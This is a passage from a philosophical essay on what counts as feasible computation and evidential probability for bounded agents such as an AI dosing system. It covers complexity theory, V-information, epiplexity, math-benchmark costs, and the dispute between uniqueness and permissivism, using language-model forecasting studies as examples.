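Counting only completed computations suits an agent that must act at once, but it is too lenient when the agent has time to think. Suppose the system's documents list the highest safe dose of a drug as 2 mg per kilogram, the patient weighs 60 kg, and the doctor proposes 150 mg. The system has ten minutes to reply and has not yet multiplied 2 by 60. If only completed computations count, it is true at the start of the ten minutes that the system ought to approve the dose at the end, even though one multiplication would show that the dose is 30 mg too high.

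### The locked safe

A locked safe illustrates the trouble with possible computation. Suppose the safe contains an antidote that a poisoned patient needs within ten minutes. It opens with three numbers from 0 to 99, which makes a million combinations, and each takes ten seconds to dial. The right combination is 31-7-84, but the agent has no information about it. The agent could instead drive the patient to a hospital, which would probably save her.

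The agent ought to drive to the hospital rather than try to open the safe. In one sense it can open the safe, because it is able to dial 31, 7 and 84 in ten seconds. If that were enough, it ought to stay and dial. But it has no way of picking out those numbers. In ten minutes it could try 60 combinations, which gives it a 0.006% chance of success, and trying them all would take about 116 days.

The same ambiguity affects computation. For any question with a yes-or-no answer, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. Both programs are very short, and an agent can easily run either. If being able to run a program that prints the right answer counts as being able to compute it, the agent can immediately answer every such question, including whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. This standard makes the agent logically omniscient again.

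Requiring a proof as well as an answer does not solve the problem. If a proof is short enough to write out in the time available, some program prints it. The agent could run that program only in the sense that it could dial 31-7-84 without knowing that this is the combination. Skipper and Bjerring's theory has a similar gap, since an agent able to perform 40 steps of inference may be unable to find the right 40.

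Requiring a known method closes this gap. The agent must have a procedure that specifies what to do at each stage, and good reason to expect it to produce the answer in time. Trying every combination meets this requirement if the agent has four months, but not if it has ten minutes. Dialling 31-7-84 does not meet it, because the agent has no more reason to expect those numbers to work than any others.

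This definition still has unclear cases. A language model may retrieve a method only after some reasoning steps, or may be able to describe a method but fail to recognize that it applies. The time spent finding the method should count toward the method's total time.

### Why complexity classes do not settle single cases

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory problems require, where a "problem" is an infinite family of questions of different sizes. As with the traders in logical induction, an algorithm is efficient if its number of steps grows at most polynomially, here with the size of the question.

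*On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) applies complexity theory to moral decisions and introduces it with the example of a salad bar. A customer who takes every ingredient he likes has to consider each one only once. But some ingredients taste good separately and terrible together, so finding the best salad may require considering every combination. Each added ingredient doubles the number of combinations. With 30 ingredients there are over a billion, and imagining one per second would take 34 years.

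Choosing medicines can be hard for the same reason. Stenseke examines the problems a machine would face in following consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics, and concludes that most are intractable, especially if the machine must find the best possible answer. For example, some programs reason about obligations with modal logics, which add terms such as "necessarily" and "possibly" to ordinary logic. Checking whether a formula is valid in a typical modal logic is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

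Another example, cited by Stenseke, is a 1992 result by Halpern and Moses on group knowledge. Adding distributed knowledge to a logic for several agents doesn't change the complexity of checking validity, but adding common knowledge makes the check take exponential time in the worst case.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and suggests that tractability could limit what a moral theory may reasonably expect of agents. The first conclusion is plausible if a perfect machine must find the best option in every possible case. But complexity results don't show whether the dosing system can choose the best medicines for one patient. For any finite list of questions, even a single question, there is an efficient program with the answers written into it. So if we apply the definition based on efficient algorithms to single questions, every answer counts as feasible for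 the agent, just as it does under the definition based on possible computation.

If the definition applies to families of questions, it gives the wrong answer in many practical cases. Suppose a computer performs a billion steps per second and has to choose a combination of medicines for a patient from a list of 30. An exponential algorithm that checks all 2³⁰ combinations, one per step, finishes in about a second. A polynomial algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰ steps for *n* medicines counts as efficient but needs nearly a week. The growth rate does matter for longer lists, since the exponential algorithm would take about 37 years with 60 medicines. But what the computer can do for this patient depends on the number of medicines, the speed of the machine and the deadline.

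Stenseke acknowledges that agents also use experience, rules of thumb and knowledge of the particular case, and that it can be hard to tell whether another strategy would succeed where an exhaustive search fails. The complexity results are better evidence against a general demand than against a particular one. For example, perhaps no efficient machine can meet the demand "always find the best treatment", even though for each patient there is a machine that would find it.

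An efficient algorithm may exist without anyone having discovered it, and an agent cannot use it until someone does. Much of complexity theory relies on unproved conjectures that certain algorithms do not exist. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that it had disproved one of these conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and released its model's output so that experts could examine it. The hypothesis implies that certain logic problems always require roughly exponential time in the worst case. If it is false, faster algorithms exist for these problems than most experts had assumed, though not necessarily efficient ones.

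| Definition | The multiplication, with ten minutes to do it | The safe's combination, with ten minutes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual computation | No credit until the agent has done it | No credit |
| Possible computation | Credit | Credit |
| Known method | Credit | No credit |
| Efficient algorithm | Credit | Credit for this one safe, perhaps not for safes in general |

### How much a limited reader can use

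An agent that can't fully work out an answer may still be able to improve its guess. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures how much a clue helps a computationally limited reader make predictions. A prediction assigns a probability to each possible answer. If it gives the true answer probability *p*, its loss is log₂(1/*p*) bits. The loss is 0 bits if the true answer was given a probability of 100%, 1 bit if 50%, and about 6.6 bits if 1%.

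Let *V* be the set of predictors that the reader is allowed to use, *Q* the answer it wants to predict, and *C* the clue. *H*ᵥ(*Q*) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in *V* can achieve without the clue, and *H*ᵥ(*Q* given *C*) is the lowest it can achieve with it. The *V-information* that the clue carries about the answer is the difference:

*I*ᵥ(*C* → *Q*) = *H*ᵥ(*Q*) − *H*ᵥ(*Q* given *C*).

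Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore the clue, so V-information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information, the standard measure from Claude Shannon's information theory, which places no limit on computation.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and sends the result as an encrypted one-bit message. The sender uses a public-key system, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but decrypting requires a private key. The sender creates a new pair of keys for each message. Without the message, the best prediction is 50% for each result, which gives a loss of 1 bit.

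| Reader of the encrypted message | Lowest average loss | V-information |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation, no private key | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Efficient, with the private key | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Efficient, without the private key | Almost 1 bit | Almost 0 bits |

The unlimited reader gets the full bit because the public key determines the private key, which it can therefore calculate. If the encryption is secure, an efficient reader without the private key can do hardly better than chance. Even if it could raise its chance of guessing correctly to 50.1%, the message would carry only about three millionths of a bit for it. (The system must mix some randomness into each message. Otherwise the reader could encrypt both possible results with the public key and see which one matched.)

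In Shannon's theory, processing a clue can never increase the information it carries about something else, but processing can increase V-information. If someone decrypts the message, the decrypted text carries a full bit for a reader who could learn nothing from the encrypted text. Decryption creates usable information for that reader, although a reader with unlimited computing power could already have worked it out.

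Calculating can reduce a bounded agent's average loss without any new observation. Before the dosing system does its long calculation, it assigns a 2% probability to X being dangerous for the patient, which gives an average loss of about 0.14 bits. The calculation removes that loss. If the system then writes "X is dangerous for this patient" in a shared record, another instance can use the conclusion even if it has no time to repeat the calculation.

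V-information does not measure how much a conclusion is worth. A record of whether the patient's next appointment is in the morning could carry a whole bit of information but make no difference to the choice of drug. The 0.14 bits from the calculation are worth 2.12 in expected value because they might prevent a harmful prescription.

V-information also depends on the best predictor in *V*, even if the reader has no way to identify it. Suppose the sender uses the same private key for every message. Some efficient predictor has that key written into it and decrypts every message perfectly. If *V* contains all efficient predictors, it contains this one, so each message carries a full bit of V-information even for a reader who, as with the safe's combination, doesn't know the key. Creating a new key for each message avoids the problem, because a single predictor then has to work for every possible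 key. If V-information is to measure what an agent can use, *V* should include only predictors the agent could find with its own methods.

### What AlphaZero learned from the rules

A related proposal separates patterns that a limited observer can learn from whatever still looks random to it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs that assign probabilities to some data *Z* within a time limit *T*. They choose the program *g* for which this total is smallest:

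length of *g* in bits + average of log₂(1/*g*(*Z*)).

Here *g*(*Z*) is the probability that the program assigns to the data that occur. The first term is the length of the description of the patterns, and the second is the additional length needed to specify everything the patterns do not determine. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the *epiplexity* of the data and the second the *time-bounded entropy*.

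A million tosses of a fair coin have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and very little epiplexity, since there is no pattern to learn. A long sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose one turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The sequence has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines all of it. But if the generator is secure, an efficient observer cannot exploit this, so the time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits.

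AlphaZero shows why epiplexity is useful. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, but the trained network takes up megabytes and plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues argue that for a limited observer, a description of the algorithm is very different from the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialized chips. Under older theories, by contrast, a fixed procedure cannot add much information to what it starts with, which suggests that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

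Suppose two systems each have one second to choose a chess move. One has only the rules, and the other also has AlphaZero's network. The rules imply the same best move for both, but if that move is a queen sacrifice that wins in thirty moves, perhaps only the system with the network can recognize in a second that it is best. In that case, we can credit only that system with the conclusion.

Finzi and colleagues also studied cellular automata. Each begins with a row of black and white cells, and at each step a fixed rule sets every cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the colours of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. For one rule, the models quickly learned to predict the result. For another, called rule 30, they made no progress, so the result was effectively random for them even though the starting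 row completely determined it. For a third, rule 54, they kept improving with more computation.

More computation usually increases epiplexity and reduces time-bounded entropy, because the observer can find more patterns. A further experiment with rule 54 was an exception. Models with limited computation seem to have learned a growing collection of moving patterns and what happens when these collide. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that worked out the intermediate steps one by one did better, and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because the model had found the simple rule and could now apply it repeatedly. More computation can therefore change which method is best, as well as how far the agent gets with it.

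Epiplexity counts the length of the program, including any answer written into it. Adding a 256-bit private key to a program would lengthen it by far more bits than the key would remove from the description of a one-bit message. But if the same key protects a million bits of messages, the best program includes the key. The messages then have almost no time-bounded entropy for someone who can see the encrypted text, even if nobody can find the key, because the time limit applies to running the best program, not to finding it. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could allow only programs that a given training procedure could reach, which would bring their measure closer to the definition based on known methods.

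### Open problems at $300 each

A benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems offers a practical test of how feasibility depends on the budget. The research organization Epoch AI introduced it in September 2026, with 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that all 68 were open in August and that Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

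Five models each made one attempt at every problem. An attempt ended when the model solved the problem, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different software. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

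| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These results suggest that, on a given budget, Astra may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another. Two of the six attempts at problem 74 succeeded for less than $100, and all six for less than $300. If those attempts are typical, Astra has about a one-in-three chance of solving the problem with $100 and a very good chance with $300. Six attempts with varying software are too few for precise estimates, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the additional attempts were less systematic and are not benchmark scores.

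One attempt disproved the conjecture in Problem 1, which dates back to 1931, but it cost $405. The official limit was $300, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the attempt from the score. It could exceed the limit because Astra's prices were not yet public during the main run, and the software measured spending at another model's lower prices. Attempts that reached $300 by that measure had really spent $545–572. The same model, using the same method, could solve the problem only on the larger budget.

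An agent may be able to solve a problem and still lack good reason to try, because it usually has to decide whether to start before it knows which problems it can solve. Suppose Astra knew only that it solved about 3% of such problems, at a cost of up to $300 per attempt, and that a solution to problem 74 was worth $5,000. The expected benefit of an attempt would be about $150, half the maximum cost. On that evidence, problem 74 would not be worth starting unless most failures showed up early, even though Astra would probably solve it.

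Problem 548 makes it harder to extend Kiesewetter's general constraint to calculations. The extended constraint depends on what the agent would conclude if it did as it ought. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, and only one of three attempts at this problem succeeded. There may be no fact about whether the next attempt would succeed. If there isn't, the case resembles a choice between two equally promising databases, only one of which contains the warning. Until an attempt succeeds, we can't say that the agent ought later to act on the result.

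Spending more did not help with most of the problems. Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining 63. But other systems or people could solve some of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which lists solutions from any source, had recorded 17 solved problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Whether a problem is feasible depends on the agent and its resources as well as on the problem.

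The way an agent organizes its search can also determine whether a computation fits its budget. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which coordinates several AI agents, settled nine of the 353 statements in an earlier collection taken from Erdős problems. A Russian news report, *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), puts the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem. When researchers tested a simpler agent on the same nine, it solved them all but cost more on the hardest ones.

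Epoch AI's test may also underestimate what the models worked out, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more effort than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in 2026, its written proof was 18 pages, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. A system might find a correct argument and run out of money before it can formalize it. If it then had to make a decision, the argument would still be good evidence, provided the system had checked it reasonably well.

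### The regress of deciding how much to compute

Deciding whether a calculation is worth doing also takes time, so an agent could ask how much time to spend on that decision, and so on. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes this regress as a series of decision problems. In the dosing case, the first problem, *D*₀, is whether to recommend X or Y. The next, *D*₁, adds the choice of which calculation, if any, to do first. *D*₂ adds different ways of choosing a calculation, *D*₃ adds ways of choosing among those, and there is no obvious place to stop.

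If each problem is an incomplete description of the agent's situation, it is unclear which one determines what the agent ought to do. Some theorists use a limit that includes every level. Others try to show that, above a certain level, rational deliberation always leads to the same action. Thorstad points out that as the level rises, these descriptions become less like the problems bounded agents face. The computation needed to solve each problem grows rapidly with its level, while the benefits of adding another level soon diminish.

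Many theorists treat an action as rational if it results from rational deliberation, a view Thorstad calls the way of indirection. To illustrate a difficulty with this view, he describes someone who needs a hotel room near a conference and decides to book the first one that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This is a sensible way to save time, but it leads her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely acceptable one at the top of her price range. On this view, her booking is rational because her method was, although she had more reason to book the other room.

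Thorstad's main objection is that this view forces us to judge action, deliberation and thinking about deliberation in the same way. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Their reasoning has gone wrong, but there is evidence that they are aware they might be mistaken, so the fault may not lie in how they monitor their thinking. To say where the fault lies, we need to be able to judge these three levels differently.

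An alternative is to weaken the standards of rationality, for example by requiring only a good enough choice. Thorstad rejects this too and proposes level separation, which assesses actions separately from the deliberation that produces them. It can be rational to use a quick search rule even if the rule sometimes leads to an irrational booking. Similarly, the dosing system can have good reason to recommend a drug without first solving a problem that includes every level.

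Even with level separation, we still need a definition of feasible computation. Suppose the dosing system sensibly skips a calculation that would have shown X to be dangerous, and recommends X. It deliberated well, but whether its recommendation was right still depends on which conclusions we count as available to it. If we count only those it could reach in time by a method it knows and ought to use, the recommendation was right too.

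In practice, the regress often matters less at each level because there is less to gain. Suppose the full calculation reveals every danger but causes a delay that reduces its value by 0.5, from 2.12 to 1.62. A quicker check finds 80% of dangers with a loss of 0.1, so it is worth 0.8 × 2.12 − 0.1, or about 1.60. The full calculation is slightly better, but the system should not give up even 0.1 to choose between them, since it would lose only about 0.02 by choosing wrongly.

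Choosing carefully could save a great deal of time when the difference is larger, such as when one method takes a minute and another takes a year. But the agent does not have to make every such choice itself while a patient is waiting. A developer could use thousands of past cases to test several rules for when to calculate, then give the agent the rule that worked best.

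## Whether a body of evidence supports exactly one conclusion

Finding the right probability can be hard even when there is nothing left to calculate. Suppose the dosing system's only evidence about X is that 20 similar patients took it with the same medicines and none were harmed. Twenty patients are too few to show that X is perfectly safe. To estimate the risk to the next patient, the system needs a prior, which is the probability it gives each possible rate of harm before considering the data.

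Laplace's rule treats every rate of harm from 0 to 100% as equally probable beforehand. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary patients to the data, one harmed and one unharmed, so the chance of harm to the next patient is 1/22, or about 4.5%. X is then worth 5.0, and the system ought to recommend Y, which is worth 6. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also use when they know very little, in effect adds half a harmed patient and half an unharmed one. The chance of harm is then 0.5/21, or about 2.4%, so X is worth 7.4 and is the better choice.

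| Patients so far, all unharmed | Chance of harm by Laplace's rule | Chance of harm with the Jeffreys prior | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | Y on both |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% | Y by Laplace's rule, X with the Jeffreys prior |
| 30 | 3.1% | 1.6% | X on both |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.2% | X on both |

With enough patients the choice of prior stops mattering, but for any number from 13 to 25 the two priors lead to opposite recommendations. The priors differ in how probable they make each rate of harm before any patients are observed. Under either prior, twenty unharmed patients in a row have a probability of 67% if the true rate of harm is 2% and 36% if it is 5%, so the data favour the lower rate.

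### One agent or several

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude to a claim, while permissivism holds that it sometimes allows several. Schultheis (2016) introduces the dispute in *Living on the Edge* with two jurors, Matt and Abby, who review the same evidence separately. Matt becomes confident that the defendant is innocent, and Abby that he is guilty. One of them must be wrong about the defendant. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them has also been less than fully rational, whereas permissivism leaves open that both may have been fully rational.

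Permissivism can be a claim about one agent or about different agents. According to intrapersonal permissivism, a single system that knows only about the 20 patients may rationally adopt a credence of either 4.5% or 2.4%. Interpersonal permissivism allows two systems to rationally hold different credences because they started with different priors, even if only one credence is rational for each.

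If only the interpersonal claim is true, the evidence-relative ought is still definite for each system, but it depends on the system's prior as well as its evidence. If the intrapersonal claim is true, a single system's evidence may not determine what it ought to recommend, and some philosophers would then replace its one probability with a range. Neither result requires the evidence to support opposite beliefs, as it would have to in the jurors' case. Both priors make harm very unlikely, but a difference of about two percentage points in its probability is enough to change the recommendation.

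The modern debate began with Roger White's 2005 article. *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?* (Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield, 2023) reports that more than 80 papers on permissivism had followed by January 2023.

### White's pill

White argues that permissivism would make rational belief arbitrary. Suppose a juror's evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could study the evidence for a week, or take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either way she would end up with a belief that her evidence permits, so if that is all that matters, the pill is as good as the week of study. But the pill is plainly a bad way to find out whether someone is guilty, so White concludes that the evidence can't have permitted both beliefs.

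In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends permissivism by appealing to epistemic standards, which are roughly a person's rules for moving from evidence to belief. A rational person thinks her own standards are likely to lead her to the truth. She therefore has a good reason not to take a pill that might give her a belief that conflicts with them, even if she accepts that somebody with other standards could rationally hold that belief.

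The dosing case shows how much a system would expect to lose by taking the pill. A system that uses Laplace's rule values Y at 6 and X at 5.0, so it would expect to get 5.5 by tossing a coin to choose between them, which is 0.5 less than by choosing Y. A system with the Jeffreys prior would expect to lose about 0.7 by tossing the coin, so neither system has any reason to do it.

This reply defends only the interpersonal claim. If a single juror's standards allowed either belief, they would give her no reason to refuse the pill, and White's objection would apply in full.

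It also raises the question of why she should keep her standards. She may have acquired them from her school or her community, as an AI system acquires its habits of estimation from training. Schoenfield argues that if permissivism is true, many worries about such influences disappear. Learning that she would have had different standards if she had grown up elsewhere doesn't show a person that her own are irrational, but it does show her that her confidence in their reliability is partly an accident. Someone at another school would have been just as confident in different standards.

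### Whether rationality is still worth having

In *Immoderately rational*, Horowitz turns this worry into an argument about why anyone should want to be rational. The example is a pamphlet from a company that offers to make your little brother epistemically rational by gently scrambling his brain. The procedure would be a good present if rational credences were the most accurate ones he could have. A defender of uniqueness can say that they are, at least as far as a rational person can tell.

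The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, helps to explain why. It is the square of the difference between a credence and the outcome, with 1 for a claim that turns out true and 0 for one that turns out false, so lower scores are better. If an agent's credence is *p*, the score it expects from holding some credence *c* is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

This is lowest when *c* equals *p*. So an agent with the one rational credence expects every other credence to be less accurate.

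A moderate permissivist, who thinks that evidence permits a range of credences but not all of them, can't say this. Suppose the permitted range runs from 2.4% to 4.5%, and the system's credence is 2.4%. By the formula, it expects an irrational credence of 2.3% to be more accurate than a rational one of 4.5%. If it had to hand its decision to another system, it would prefer the one with the irrational credence, which would also recommend X.

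An extreme permissivist avoids the difficulty by counting every coherent credence as rational. But then a system that started out almost certain that X was harmless, or almost certain that it was deadly, would be as rational as any other. That comes close to letting wishful thinking determine what an agent ought to do, which was the main objection to Ross's Subjective View.

The moderate permissivist can accept Horowitz's result and deny that it matters much. Each rational agent still expects its own credence to be the most accurate, so it has no reason to give that credence up. Uniqueness doesn't provide a reason that would persuade everyone either, because a coherent agent with an irrational credence of 10% also expects that credence to be the most accurate. The argument shows only that moderate permissivists have a more complicated account of what makes rationality valuable.

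### What calling people rational is for

Several permissivists replied to White that his arguments threaten only the intrapersonal claim. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, therefore argue against the interpersonal claim, that different agents can rationally reach different conclusions from the same evidence. They start from the practice of criticizing other people's beliefs as irrational. This criticism pressures people to reason in certain ways, so the practice needs an explanation. They propose that it helps people rely on one another. If everyone draws conclusions by the same rules, you can accept a stranger's conclusion without seeing her evidence, because you would have reached the same one from that evidence. The practice would serve this purpose badly if rational people could reach different conclusions from the same evidence,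 so the best explanation of the practice supports uniqueness.

The argument has some force when a doctor asks the dosing system for advice. Suppose she follows Laplace's rule and the system uses the Jeffreys prior. If it only recommends X, she may give the patient a drug she would have ruled out on the same evidence. She could avoid this if the system told her about the 20 patients, but a system that had read 10,000 pages could not pass on everything.

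Trust does not require perfect agreement, however. People rely on one another's estimates of distance and cost even though careful estimates differ, and it would be enough if rational people usually reached similar conclusions. The benefits of uniformity are a good reason for hospitals to adopt and publish a single prior, just as a country benefits when everyone drives on the same side of the road. But those benefits don't show that the evidence from the 20 patients supported that prior before the hospitals adopted it.

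### The edge of the permitted range

Schultheis's own argument concerns credences near the limits of what the evidence allows. Suppose again that the evidence permits credences from 2.4% to 4.5%, and that the system is sure about the middle of this range but not about exactly where it ends. The argument then runs as follows:

- The system is certain that a credence of 3.4% is permissible, but thinks that 4.5% might not be.
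- It is irrational to hold a credence that might be impermissible when another is certainly permissible.
- So a credence of 4.5% is irrational, although it was supposed to lie within the permitted range.

*Life on the edge* (2021) explains that Schultheis thinks every motivation for permissivism allows such situations. If these situations are impossible, either permissivism is false or its usual motivations are mistaken.

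In *Uniqueness and Modesty*, Bradley (2021) argues that permissivists can resist this argument. It depends on what an agent should be certain of, and permissivists can ask why a system should be certain that a credence of 3.4% is permissible but uncertain about 4.5%. If a rational system can recognize that its credence is rational, it can do so at the edge of the permissible range as well as in the middle. Bradley also notes that the argument does not apply if the evidence permits only two precise credences, such as 0.3 and 0.7. This might hold for the 20 patients if Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior were the only acceptable starting points, since there would be no safer credence in between.

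It is also doubtful that an agent should prefer the credence that is most certain to be permissible. A system that moved from 4.5% to 3.4% for this reason would change its recommendation from Y to X without having learned anything about the drug, and the new credence would be less accurate by its own standards. It would be changing a patient's treatment to make its credence easier to defend, which is a poor reason.

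Permissivists still have to explain why the range ends where it does. Adding ten harmed and ten unharmed imaginary patients would make the estimated chance of harm 25%, which seems far too high after 20 real patients without harm. An objector can fairly ask why adding half a patient or one patient of each kind is acceptable but adding ten is not. Permissivists can answer that 20 imaginary patients would count for as much as all the real data, but this does not identify a precise limit.

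### Truth, error and the missing prior

Thomas Kelly's case for permissivism starts from William James's observation that people who form beliefs have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. A person could avoid all error by believing nothing, or gain many truths by believing everything. Kelly thinks people may weigh these aims differently, so the same evidence could make different attitudes rational for them. For example, two doctors might both be 96% confident that the next patient will not be harmed, but one believes it while the other, who is more afraid of error, suspends judgment.

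This is plausible for belief, but a choice between drugs depends on credences, and the argument has problems when applied to them. Suppose a system's credence in harm is 2.4%, and it decides to count its errors double in cases where harm occurs. It then expects a credence of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), or about 4.7%, to score best, so it would recommend Y. But if it adopts 4.7% and applies the same weighting again, it has to move to 8.9%, then to 16%, and so on towards certainty. The weighting also counts the same concern twice, because the value of −100 already reflects how bad it would be to overlook a danger.

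A better argument for permissivism is that nobody has found a prior that the evidence itself requires. Even treating all possibilities alike gives different results depending on how one describes them. If every rate of harm is equally probable, there is a 25% chance that the rate is below one in four. If every value of the square root of the rate is equally probable, the chance is 50%, although both descriptions cover the same possibilities.

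The Jeffreys prior, which makes that chance one in three, gives the same answer under either description. Laplace's rule has a different advantage, because it makes every possible number of harmed patients out of 20 equally probable before any patient takes the drug. *LLM-Prior* (2025) tested a language model as a source of priors. When given a situation with no information, the model chose the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule, which the paper calls the correct and standard choice. A statistician who preferred the Jeffreys prior would disagree, and the data from the 20 patients could not show which of them was right.

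Defenders of uniqueness can reply that there may be one correct prior that nobody has identified. They can also reply that a real dosing system always has more evidence than this, including some information about how often drugs interact, which might favour one of the priors. But the system would need a further prior to weigh that information, and the same question arises about that prior. If there is a correct prior that nobody can identify, there is a fact about which drug the system ought to recommend, but the system cannot use it. The example of the 20 patients is therefore a good argument for interpersonal permissivism about credences that guide action, though not a proof of it.

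### Agents that have reasoned to different points

Agents with the same evidence can assign different probabilities because one has done more calculation, and such differences have nothing to do with permissivism. Suppose two agents see the same number near 10¹⁰⁰. One has noticed only that it is odd and gives it a 0.87% chance of being prime, while the other has also ruled out 3 and 5 as factors and gives it a 1.63% chance. Neither has made a mistake, and they do not disagree about what the digits support, because the first agent would accept the higher figure once it did the same checks. By contrast, a system that uses Laplace's rule and one that uses the Jeffreys prior would still draw different probabilities from the same data, however much they calculated.

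*Nothing on my mind* (2019) similarly distinguishes a person who changes her belief capriciously, by taking White's pill, from one who changes it because she has noticed a consequence of her evidence that she had missed.

For a bounded agent, uniqueness should therefore be the claim that its evidence and the reasoning it has done so far together support exactly one credence. This is more realistic than requiring everyone to have finished reasoning, but it isn't obviously true. Two systems could have the same records of earlier patients and do the same reasoning, yet give different weight to the 50 whose kidneys were as weak as the new patient's.

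People with the same standards can also reach different answers by good methods. In Thorstad's example of the distant tree, two people with the same evidence might each take a single sample from memory, and one might answer "pine" and the other "birch". Both used a reasonable method for the time they had, but the evidence made a pine 70% likely for both of them.

### Language models with the same documents

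Researchers can give several language models identical documents and compare the probabilities they report. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found that seven models predicting 104 football matches under the same conditions agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.943 between two models' probabilities. Highly correlated probabilities can still differ. If one model's probabilities were always two percentage points higher than another's, the correlation would be perfect, but the difference could still change a decision such as which drug to recommend.

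Models' forecasts sometimes differ greatly from those of well-informed people. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded search results about 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open, then gave the same results to four models. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. The models had all read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer could be yes only if the number was exactly 226. Three of them still gave yes a probability between 0.43 and 0.60, while the market probability was 0.06. Traders may have had other information, but the limit alone makes the models' figures look much too high. On another question, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 American football game for news of an upcoming one, while the other three models read the same pages correctly.

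These are errors in reading the evidence, so they do not show that the evidence permits several conclusions. Tao and colleagues told one of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the outcomes and had it diagnose the worst forecasts. It attributed only a small share of the shortfall to misreading and most of it to information missing from the documents. Missing information can explain why models do worse than the market, but not why they differ from one another.

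A model's probabilities can also conflict with each other. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compared seven models' direct estimates of an event's probability with the figures implied by their estimates of the separate ways it could happen. The two most coherent models were consistent to within about two percentage points on average, roughly the gap between Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that incoherence varied across 15 models. On 48 of 100 occasions in its main test, one model's share price forecasts allowed a sure profit of at least 0.1% of the amount staked.

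The way researchers ask a model for a probability affects the result. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 for probabilities for 100 events, which gave a Brier score of 0.165. When they asked for a yes or no ten times and used the share of yes answers, the score was 0.239. The evidence was the same both times, so the difference shows only that the two methods measure different things.

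If the facts a model can recall count as its evidence, two models given the same documents can still have different evidence, because they may have learned different facts. When the four models in *ForecastGym* made forecasts without any documents, their average Brier scores ranged from 0.258 to 0.300, which suggests that they differed in background knowledge or in how well they used it.

A difference between two models would support permissivism only if it remained after researchers had ruled out all these explanations and given both models the same reasoning to consider. Even then, a defender of uniqueness could say that one of the models had the wrong prior, since the experiment could show that two careful reasoners disagree but not that both are rational.

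Agreement between models is no better evidence for uniqueness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the correlation between six models' errors rose from 0.42 for events before their training ended to 0.62 for later events, perhaps because they all fell back on the same cautious estimates. If every model had learned Laplace's rule from the same textbooks, they would all put the risk to the next patient at 4.5% and recommend Y, but their agreement would not make the 20 patients stronger evidence for that figure.

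## What to do when evidential probability is indeterminate

For the dosing system with 20 unharmed patients, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 2.4% to 4.5%, depending on the prior. The threshold of 3.6% lies inside that range. Calling such a probability indeterminate could mean four different things:

- *A range:* the evidence supports no single probability, only the whole range from 2.4% to 4.5%.
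- *Several permitted values:* the system should have one sharp credence, but the evidence permits more than one, as permissivists hold.
- *An unknowable value:* the evidence supports exactly one probability, but nobody can find out which.
- *A vague body of evidence:* it is unclear whether some item belongs to the system's evidence at all.

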